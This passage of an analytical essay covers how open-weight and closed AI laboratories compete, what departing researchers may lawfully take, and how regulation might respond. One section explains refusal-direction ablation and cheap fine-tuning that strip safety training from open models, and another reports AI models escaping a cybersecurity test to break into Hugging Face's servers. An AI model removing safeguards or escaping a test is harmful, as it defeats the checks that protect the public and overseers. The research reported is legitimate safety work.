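Access to chips should favour American companies, which can buy Nvidia's best. It may explain some of Reflection's delay, but Chinese companies have had to work with worse chips for years. Time spent building models seems more important. Moonshot had been building them for more than three years when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Beam was Reflection's first. Reflection has already started training a successor, but FutureSearch doubts this will be enough and gives the company an 8% chance of having the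 top open-weight model before 2028.

The business model is a more lasting problem. An open-weight developer gives away its most expensive product, and other companies can sell access to it. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on the OpenRouter marketplace between May and September 2025. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, as summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, most companies that publish weights make their money elsewhere. Nvidia sells chips, IBM sells consulting, and Alibaba and Google want customers for their clouds. Thinking Machines has Tinker, but Reflection was still working out what to charge for its hosted service when Beam came out.

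RedMonk also says that China uses open weights to pursue its goal of leading in AI by 2030, and that it supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai with measures including an $8 billion state fund. Open weights probably make commercial sense for these companies too, since foreign customers that won't send data to a Chinese service may still run a Chinese model on their own machines. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. The American start-ups' position seems to support his view. They have had little trouble raising money or hiring able people, but it is unclear whether they can earn enough to keep paying for new models.

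American developers may also be at a disadvantage in data. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this complaint in an August essay, according to Fortune (2026). An American start-up that covertly distilled Claude could expect a lawsuit, while Anthropic has found it hard to stop companies in China from doing the same. This disadvantage can't explain the whole gap, since distillation doesn't account for all Chinese progress.

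### Founders who went back

Large companies have hired back some of the people who left. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two of Thinking Machines' co-founders, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta, according to the encyclopedia entry *Thinking Machines Lab*.

Thinking Machines released Inkling six months after Zoph and Metz left, and Inkling 2 Small soon after. As with Alibaba's Qwen team, losing senior people did not stop the work, though it may have delayed it. Closed laboratories can also learn from returning researchers what open-weight start-ups leave out of their papers.

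A large company can also try to buy the whole start-up. In October 2026, Nvidia was reported to be in talks to invest more in Reflection or acquire it, but Turing Post says no deal had resulted.

### Developers that stopped publishing their best models

OpenAI was the first well-known laboratory to stop releasing the weights of its language models. It published GPT-2's weights in 2019, then released no other language model's weights until gpt-oss in August 2025.

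Mistral released Mistral Large as a closed model in February 2024, within a year of the company's founding. Mistral Medium 3 was closed too, as Willison (2025) noted in *Medium is the new large*. Mistral then released Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The licence for Large 4 is stricter and requires companies that want to offer the model as a service to buy a commercial licence from Mistral.

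Meta has also alternated between open and closed releases. It published its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised new open models later. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model distilled from Muse Spark. Fortune suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

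On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model based on Muse Spark 1.2. It scored 76.4 on a coding test on which Kimi K3 scored 85. According to Marshall, businesses with revenue above $20 million need a separate deal with Meta to offer the model as a paid service. The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that Meta's strongest models, called Muse Wonder, remain available only through Meta's own services.

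Some Chinese developers are becoming more restrictive as well. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. It has since published the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8-Max, but under a licence that limits commercial use. Moonshot's licence terms are stricter for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2. RedMonk finds that developers are also waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that the reasons are now more often commercial than related to safety.

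DeepSeek has said that it will not switch to closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 13 points ahead of the next open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, so if Moonshot stopped publishing its best models, the measured lag of open-weight models would jump even if no developer had become worse at building them.

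## What the law lets a departing researcher take, and whether restrictions work

As developers publish less of their best work, rivals have more reason to hire the people who did it. What those people may take with them depends on where they work. Imagine a Chinese citizen who works at a frontier laboratory in California on a temporary visa. She leaves for a laboratory in London, then for one in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, and finally wants to return to the United States.

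### Leaving a laboratory in California

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from joining a rival for a set time. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872, and a law in force since 2024 extends this to clauses signed elsewhere. A researcher in California can therefore join a competitor immediately after resigning.

Trade secret law limits what a departing researcher may take. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It doesn't protect the general skills people gain on the job.

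| What she takes | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Copies of secret code, data or weights | Unlawful without permission |
| A secret data recipe she remembers | Unlawful to disclose or use, but hard to detect |
| Knowledge that a method failed | Can be a trade secret, but very hard to enforce |
| The ability to diagnose a failing training run | Hers to use anywhere |

Trade secret law has no general exception for memory, so a secret recipe remains protected even if a departing researcher knows it by heart. If a new colleague proposes a method and she replies that her old team tried it without success, she may be disclosing a trade secret, though her former employer will almost certainly never find out.

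In some states outside California, an employer can argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the employee will inevitably use the employer's secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that California courts reject this argument because it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes. They require evidence that the defendant actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

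Employers can still act quickly against someone who copies files. In August 2025 xAI sued former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account before taking a job at OpenAI. On 2 September federal judge Rita Lin barred him from any role there involving generative AI, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI then withdrew its offer. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's case against him was still open in June 2026.

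xAI had no such success against OpenAI itself. Its complaint pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Lin dismissed it in February 2026, writing that xAI did "not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported. xAI tried again, this time focusing on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Lin dismissed that version for good on 15 June, because employers routinely ask candidates about their past work. Beck Reed Riden notes that xAI's early win had weakened its later case. Li never started at OpenAI, so there was no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took.

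If he had started, xAI would have found it hard to prove use. Outsiders can see a rival calling the customers on a stolen list, but they can't see which file influenced a language model. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, the court relied on timing. An expert testified that nobody could have independently developed what a rival demonstrated ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. That argument is weaker for language models because several companies often release similar advances within months of each other.

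### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Copying files can also be a crime. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and US permanent resident, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software of Google's AI supercomputers.

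During this period a Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes a Zhisuan document that proposed replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so that Ding would seem to be at the office.

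In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found that by late 2023 Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). But Ding had copied the files before then, and the evidence didn't show that he had a government in mind when he copied them.

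The theft convictions stood. Each carried a maximum of ten years, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months. The sentence exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. Ding is appealing, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

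The case is weak evidence that stolen files spread capability. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The State Department nevertheless accused Zhisuan of engaging in or benefiting from the theft. In October it sanctioned Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had invested in Zhisuan; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus.

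Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that this was the first time the United States had used its 2023 intellectual-property theft law against Chinese entities. A week later, China's commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it restrict foreign entities' trade, investment and entry to China if it finds that they infringed Chinese trade secrets in ways that threaten national interests.

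### American rules on sharing knowledge

Export law also affects what the researcher's Californian employer may tell her. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, and is called a deemed export. A laboratory that designs advanced chips may therefore need a licence before it shows her the designs. It wouldn't need one if she had a green card.

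US export controls exempt published research, and most know-how about training language models is not on the control list. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May, before companies had to comply, that it was dropping the rule.

Her next employer matters too. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, to its Entity List in January 2025. Giving a listed company unpublished American technology can require a licence even when the technology is not otherwise restricted, and explaining the technology in conversation can count as giving it. If the researcher explained an unpublished Californian training method to Z.ai, she could be breaking export law as well as trade secret law. With an unlisted Chinese company, trade secret law would usually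 be the main obstacle.

Other rules apply to "US persons", who include American citizens and green-card holders wherever they live. Since October 2022 they have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if no American product is involved. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that they may also need one to support the training of AI models for Chinese parties, if they know that the models will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

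These rules still permit a lot. In general, an American citizen may take a job in Hangzhou improving a commercial chatbot. The Treasury restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies from January 2025 but exempted shares that employees receive as pay. The imagined researcher has neither citizenship nor a green card, so she stopped being a US person when she left the country.

### Leaving a laboratory in London

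British courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as the employer's secrets. A researcher's contract may also require several months' notice, which she may have to spend on "garden leave", paid but not allowed to work.

In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had six-month non-competes for some British staff working on Gemini and year-long ones for some senior researchers. Google said it used them selectively. Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind and was then at Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair about how to escape these terms.

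A year is longer than the lag of three to seven months between closed and open-weight models in June 2026, so by the time she could start a new job, anyone could probably download a model better than the one she had worked on. The recipes she remembered would be out of date, though she would still have her judgement.

A non-compete is harder to enforce across a border. If a DeepMind researcher in Britain went back to California, the courts there would treat her non-compete as void, though DeepMind could still sue her in England. If she went to Hangzhou, DeepMind might win an injunction in England and then struggle to get a Chinese court to enforce it.

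English law on secrets is similar to California's. Since *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* in 1986, courts have protected trade secrets after an employee leaves but let her use less sensitive confidential information that has become part of her own skill. Under the National Security Act 2023, taking trade secrets for a foreign power can bring up to 14 years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove the link to the foreign power, and the espionage case against Ding failed on that point.

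In November 2025 the British government published options for reforming non-competes, including a limit on their length and a complete ban.

### Leaving a laboratory in Hangzhou

Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, if the employer pays monthly compensation. The researcher may face a longer wait than in London, and she may also need the government's permission to go abroad.

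People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Chinese agencies had begun requiring people in advanced AI work whom they consider strategically important to get approval before travelling abroad. Their employers include Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). China has long held the passports of some academics and executives of state-owned companies, but Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that extending travel controls to private AI companies is new. The controls cover some founders, researchers and executives, but it is unclear whether officials choose them by seniority or by the kind of work they do.

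If she wants to start a company abroad, she also has to consider China's Regulation on Outbound Investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It bars Chinese investors from taking prohibited technology abroad and requires approval for restricted technology. According to Avcioglu's *China's stricter outbound investment regulations take effect* (2026), it applies to resident individuals as well as companies, and covers indirect transfers such as sending technical staff abroad or training people there. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says some investors had regarded these methods as a legal grey area. Freshfields' *PRC's first overarching outbound investment regulation* explains that breaches can make directors and officers personally liable and in some cases lead to criminal charges.

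The regulation covers investment, so it probably doesn't reach an employee who takes a salaried job at a foreign company. But it does make it harder for a founder to move a Chinese start-up's staff and technology to Singapore and then sell the company to an American buyer, as Manus had done.

Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and main engineers from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced that December that it was buying the company. The price was about $2 billion, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and other managers to Beijing and stopped them from leaving the country. On 27 April China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal.

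Meta complied, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using Manus's product, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Manus's managers and most of its former investors were to buy it back at about the price Meta had paid. Tencent would become the largest shareholder, with a minority stake, and Beijing planned to let the founders travel again.

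The order returned the company, but Meta may have kept some of the know-how. It had quickly built Manus into its products, including its advertising systems, and its engineers had months to learn from their new colleagues. The order probably did more to deter other founders than to recover know-how. Beijing is also considering adding AI agents to its list of controlled exports, which would make similar moves harder.

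These controls don't stop everyone. In October 2026 Nathan Chen Guangyu, a 17-year-old researcher who had helped develop cost-saving techniques for the Kimi models, left Moonshot AI and announced he was moving to the United States. The Korea Times' *Chinese teen AI prodigy Nathan Chen said to be joining US start-up* reports that he was said to be joining Discovery Loop, which former Google researchers including Jeff Dean had founded two months earlier, though neither he nor Discovery Loop had confirmed this. A senior colleague at Moonshot publicly supported his decision.

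It is unclear whether Chen needed permission to leave. Officials may not have considered him important enough to need it, or they may have approved the move. He had less to reveal than someone leaving a closed American laboratory, because Moonshot publishes its weights and many of its architectural ideas. An American employer would mainly gain his ability and what he remembers of Moonshot's unpublished data and training methods.

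### Getting back into the United States

The researcher would need a visa, and the usual one for skilled workers is the H-1B. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers, initially for one year, to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. The charge applied to people in her position, who were trying to come from London or Hangzhou, but not to people already in the country who were switching from student visas.

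A frontier laboratory that pays its best researchers millions of dollars can easily afford this, but a university or small start-up may not. A rule that took effect in February 2026 also favours higher-paid jobs in the H-1B lottery. The most accomplished researchers can apply instead for an O-1 visa, which has no lottery. It also doesn't require a degree, which may matter to someone as young as Chen.

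Since June 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred some Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas. It applies to those with links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian research serves the armed forces. President Biden kept the rule. In 2021 CSET estimated that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. The rule does not cover H-1B work visas, so it affects where people train more than where experienced researchers work.

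China, by contrast, has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants, according to The Straits Times. But the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* warns scientists that returning to China can mean losing the freedom to leave. If Chinese researchers in California take that risk seriously, Beijing's exit controls may discourage the people it is trying to bring home.

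### What non-competes did in Michigan

The best evidence on restricting movement between employers comes from Michigan, where a 1985 antitrust law also repealed the state's 80-year-old ban on non-competes, apparently by accident. Nobody had lobbied for the change, so it is unlikely to have been a response to something inventors were already doing.

In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patents to track where inventors worked. After Michigan began enforcing non-competes, its inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in states that still refused to enforce them. The effect was largest for inventors who specialised in narrow technical fields or whose skills were specific to one company.

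Non-competes therefore keep some people in place, and the effect could be larger for frontier researchers, who are highly specialised. But an 8% reduction leaves most job moves unaffected. Patent records also show a move only when someone patents an invention at both the old job and the new one.

A second study of the same event, *Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015), found that enforceable non-competes drove inventors out of Michigan to states that did not enforce them. The effect was strongest among inventors who collaborated more and whose patents had more influence. A non-compete may therefore keep a researcher from joining a local rival but lead her to leave the state. Britain faces a similar risk with DeepMind, because a researcher who dislikes British non-competes can take her first job in California.

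Research on other states also suggests that non-competes slow innovation. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) found that a typical increase in enforceability led to 16% to 19% fewer patents over the next ten years. Some evidence favours non-competes, however. Conti (2014) found that companies took on riskier research projects where courts enforced non-competes more strictly, presumably because they worried less that rivals would get the results by hiring their researchers.

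### What national restrictions did

The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to combat economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with failing to disclose links to China. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues used the affiliations on scientific papers to track researchers of Chinese origin and found that a growing number were moving from the United States to China. Of the 1,304 such researchers they surveyed at American universities, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

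This is good evidence that the China Initiative frightened researchers and weaker evidence that it made them leave. Departures were already rising before 2018, the pandemic disrupted the later years, and China was improving its offers throughout. Frightened researchers may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Most of the top Chinese AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in the United States, although the study covered most of the programme's duration.

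The October 2022 chip rule targeted a smaller group and had an immediate effect. Within days, American equipment makers withdrew staff from Chinese chip factories, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who now had to consider whether their work was still legal. One of them, Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, later gave up his American citizenship and took Chinese citizenship again.

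It is hard to tell how much this rule slowed China down, because the United States restricted exports of chip-making machines on the same day. SMIC had already made some 7-nanometre chips before the rule, and less than a year after it, Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. The people who knew how to make such chips had either stayed or already taught others. The rule may have slowed later generations of chips more, because Chinese factories had less experience with them.

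A well-known restriction that failed was the one placed on Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. Iris Chang's *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995) tells his story. In 1950 the American authorities accused him of having been a communist and revoked his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, they detained him. They then ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date.

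In 1955 the United States let Qian Xuesen leave for China during negotiations over Americans held there. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, called forcing him out "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead China's missile programme, which tested a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970.

Qian doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Soviet Union also gave China missiles to copy and sent advisers until 1960. But he was still useful after five years of delay, because China needed someone who could train engineers and organise a large programme as much as it needed his knowledge of particular designs.

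### Keeping people in or driving them away

Supporters of restrictions argue that a few people hold know-how that rivals can't get elsewhere, and that even a few months' delay matters in a fast-moving field. Opponents argue that restrictions also discourage people from coming. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, argues that broad American restrictions hurt the United States more than China, because American research depends on foreign students who mostly stay. Of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019, 83% were still in the United States in 2023. Simon adds that closing off American training pushes China to improve its own.

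Restricting departures could easily do more harm than good. About 2.3% of Sheehan and Zhuang's group left each year, so a restriction that prevented half of these departures would keep roughly one person a year for every 100 already in the country. If it put off more newcomers than that, the United States would end up with fewer researchers than it would have without the restriction.

That calculation understates the value of restrictions because it counts everyone equally, and a senior researcher who stays at OpenAI knows far more that a rival would want than a student who never arrives. A government might accept a smaller research workforce at home if it mainly wants to delay a rival, but it would not if it wants the best laboratories.

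Narrower restrictions should drive away fewer people. The order against Li applied to one engineer and the secrets he had allegedly taken, while the 2020 visa rule excludes thousands of students, most of whom have no secrets to take. Simon would keep education and basic research open and apply tighter controls only in clearly defined sensitive areas. Nusca quotes the Carnegie researcher Damien Ma as saying of China's travel controls that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

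The Australian Institute of International Affairs also prefers better funding to coercion, but suggests that governments could ask for cooling-off periods or repayment from people whose training they paid for. A cooling-off period is effectively a non-compete, so if researchers respond as Michigan's inventors did, some of the best will train or work in a country that doesn't ask for one.

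## What the spread of capability means for regulating AI

Limits on researchers do not stop capability from spreading through published weights, papers and model outputs. Governments therefore have to decide whether to slow the spread at all, and judge whether strict rules at home would push the work to another country.

### Buying time with a lead

The best-known argument for keeping a lead comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn more by studying them. He thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

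In Amodei's view, the size of the American lead limits how much American companies can slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants to widen the lead with chip controls and measures against distillation, and use part of it to work on safety.

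Others treat the same lead as a reason not to slow down. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the answer is always "larger", the United States will never use its lead to make time for safety work.

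Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Both accounts come from the companies, and it is too early to know what the delays achieved.

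### How users remove safeguards

The company behind a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A company loses these powers over any model whose weights it publishes. The published model may still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that training.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to do this. A model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers, called activations. Arditi and colleagues recorded these for harmful and harmless requests and calculated

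r = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests.

They scaled r to length one and replaced each activation x with

x − (x · r) r,

which deletes the part of x that points along r and keeps the rest. If x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), for example, the result is (0, 4). With that one direction gone, the models mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability. The method worked on all 13 open-weight chat models that the team tried, and a user can build the change permanently into the weights.

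Further training can also remove a model's safeguards, and it takes little computing power. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports stripping the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single chip.

A developer can make it harder to train a model for dangerous uses by never teaching it the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on as many as 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information that a user gave them.

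Filtering is much less promising for hacking, because a developer can't leave out programming and still have a product that programmers want. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned these fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Software companies can respond by shipping fixes faster, so this advantage for attackers may not last.

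The risk may be worse in biology. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* quotes Amodei's concern that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. This is a forecast, and the article cites no such attack. But the concern explains why he can call open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good", as Anthropic did in July, and still want safety tests for the most capable ones.

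### Military use

Open-weight models suit armed forces because a military can run one on its own isolated network, where the developer cannot see how the model is used or switch it off.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT from an early version of Meta's Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta could do little to enforce them because anyone could download the model. Days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and contractors to use Llama.

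A year later Reuters reviewed Chinese military tenders, patents and research papers and found that many referred to DeepSeek's models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco, for instance, had unveiled a vehicle for autonomous combat support that ran on DeepSeek.

These reports show that the Chinese military wants open-weight models and has experimented with them. They are weaker evidence that withholding American weights would limit its capabilities much. ChatBIT used a small, already outdated model, and Reuters found no proof that the army had deployed ChatBIT. China also now has the best open-weight models. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, argues that China's armed forces and intelligence services will use any commercial technology that helps them. If he is right, they would also have access to Chinese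 models that nobody else could download.

Armed groups without an AI industry behind them probably have the most to gain from open weights, but even they don't depend on open models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with AI that is mostly closed.

### Openness as a check on power

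In July 2026, when some American officials were reportedly considering banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. They concede that nobody can control weights after release, but argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", weakens competition and leaves very few companies in control of critical technology.

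People outside the United States have another reason to worry about this. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial in India's Hindustan Times, values open weights because they end a dependency that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight". OpenAI, which sells closed models, accepts part of the argument. Its *Introducing AI Futures* rejects both a world in which one company or a small group controls the economy and one in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions.

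One very good example supports the claim that openness helps defenders. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. According to The Indian Express, Hugging Face first investigated with a closed commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2. The example doesn't show that openness helps defenders more than attackers overall, and the developer of a closed model could solve the same problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version.

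Research is a clearer benefit of open weights. Arditi and colleagues could find the direction in models' activations that controls refusal only because they could read and change those activations. The same access also lets people remove the safeguard.

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed laboratories stand to gain if regulators examine open models more closely, and Sacks has warned that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. The Hindustan Times editorial notes that Nvidia sells more chips when there are many small developers, and that OpenAI signed a letter defending distillation after accusing DeepSeek of it.

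I think the case for openness is strong for most models and weak for any that could help a small group cause a pandemic. A rule for such models has to be able to stop a release. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi responds to critics of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, by arguing that no law can let anyone publish any model and also deal with catastrophic risks. A national law also applies only to developers it can reach. If Moonshot or DeepSeek published a dangerous model, an American rule could keep it off American websites, but people elsewhere would still have the file.

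### The claim that strict rules push development abroad

The letter's signatories warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that if the US penalised open-weight models, other countries would take the lead in them.

If the claim is that laboratories will leave, it rests on four premises:

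- Developers can move.
- Their chips and capital can move with them, or they can find replacements.
- Another country will accept them on easier terms.
- They can still serve their home market from there.

A weaker claim is that developers stay put and lose ground while foreign rivals grow. This is easy to confuse with the claim that developers move, but the historical cases support the weaker claim much better.

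### Encryption and stem cells

During most of the 1990s, American companies could freely use strong encryption at home but needed a licence to export it. Mass-market software for export generally had keys of at most 40 bits, so browser makers sold a strong version in the United States and a weak one abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one such key in eight days using computers at several institutions.

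Foreign programmers supplied encryption that American companies could not export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. Some American work also moved overseas. In 1999 RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary and hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Brisbane programmers who had already written a free encryption library. RSA could sell their software abroad because they had developed it outside the United States. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. The US government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

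All four premises held for encryption. A few people with ordinary computers could write the software, the mathematics was public, many countries allowed the work, and Americans were free to import the result. Building a frontier model takes far more equipment. The closest parallel today is a trained model's weights, which are as easy to copy as the encryption program PGP was.

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed, though private and state-funded work remained legal. Roger Pedersen, a prominent researcher, left the University of California, San Francisco for Cambridge in England that year, and newspapers treated him as the first of many to leave.

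Few others followed him, but American research suffered. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern used citations to estimate that American output fell 35% to 40% short of what it would have been without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the later recovery came from elite American universities and Americans with foreign collaborators. State money may also have helped, since California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004.

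The restriction on funding slowed the work at home for a few years, but scientists found other money and partners instead of emigrating in large numbers. Finding other money should be harder for a laboratory that needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, but private investors have been willing to pay for those.

### California and the European Union

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that this argument made no sense, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill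 that September, so Kwon's prediction was not tested.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and no frontier laboratory appears to have moved its research because of the law. This suggests that having some rules is not enough to make companies leave, though it is a weak test, since publishing a document takes little effort and Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

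The EU AI Act tests the fourth premise. Its duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, so developers can't avoid them just by moving abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the accompanying code of practice, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the law, but it stayed in Paris.

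Companies did withhold products. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 barred people and companies based in the EU from using the models that process images. Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, though its main dispute was over privacy law and training data. Warnings that companies will leave can also change a law even if none do. In November 2025, the threat of falling behind contributed to the European Commission's proposal to postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses.

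### Whether a frontier laboratory could leave

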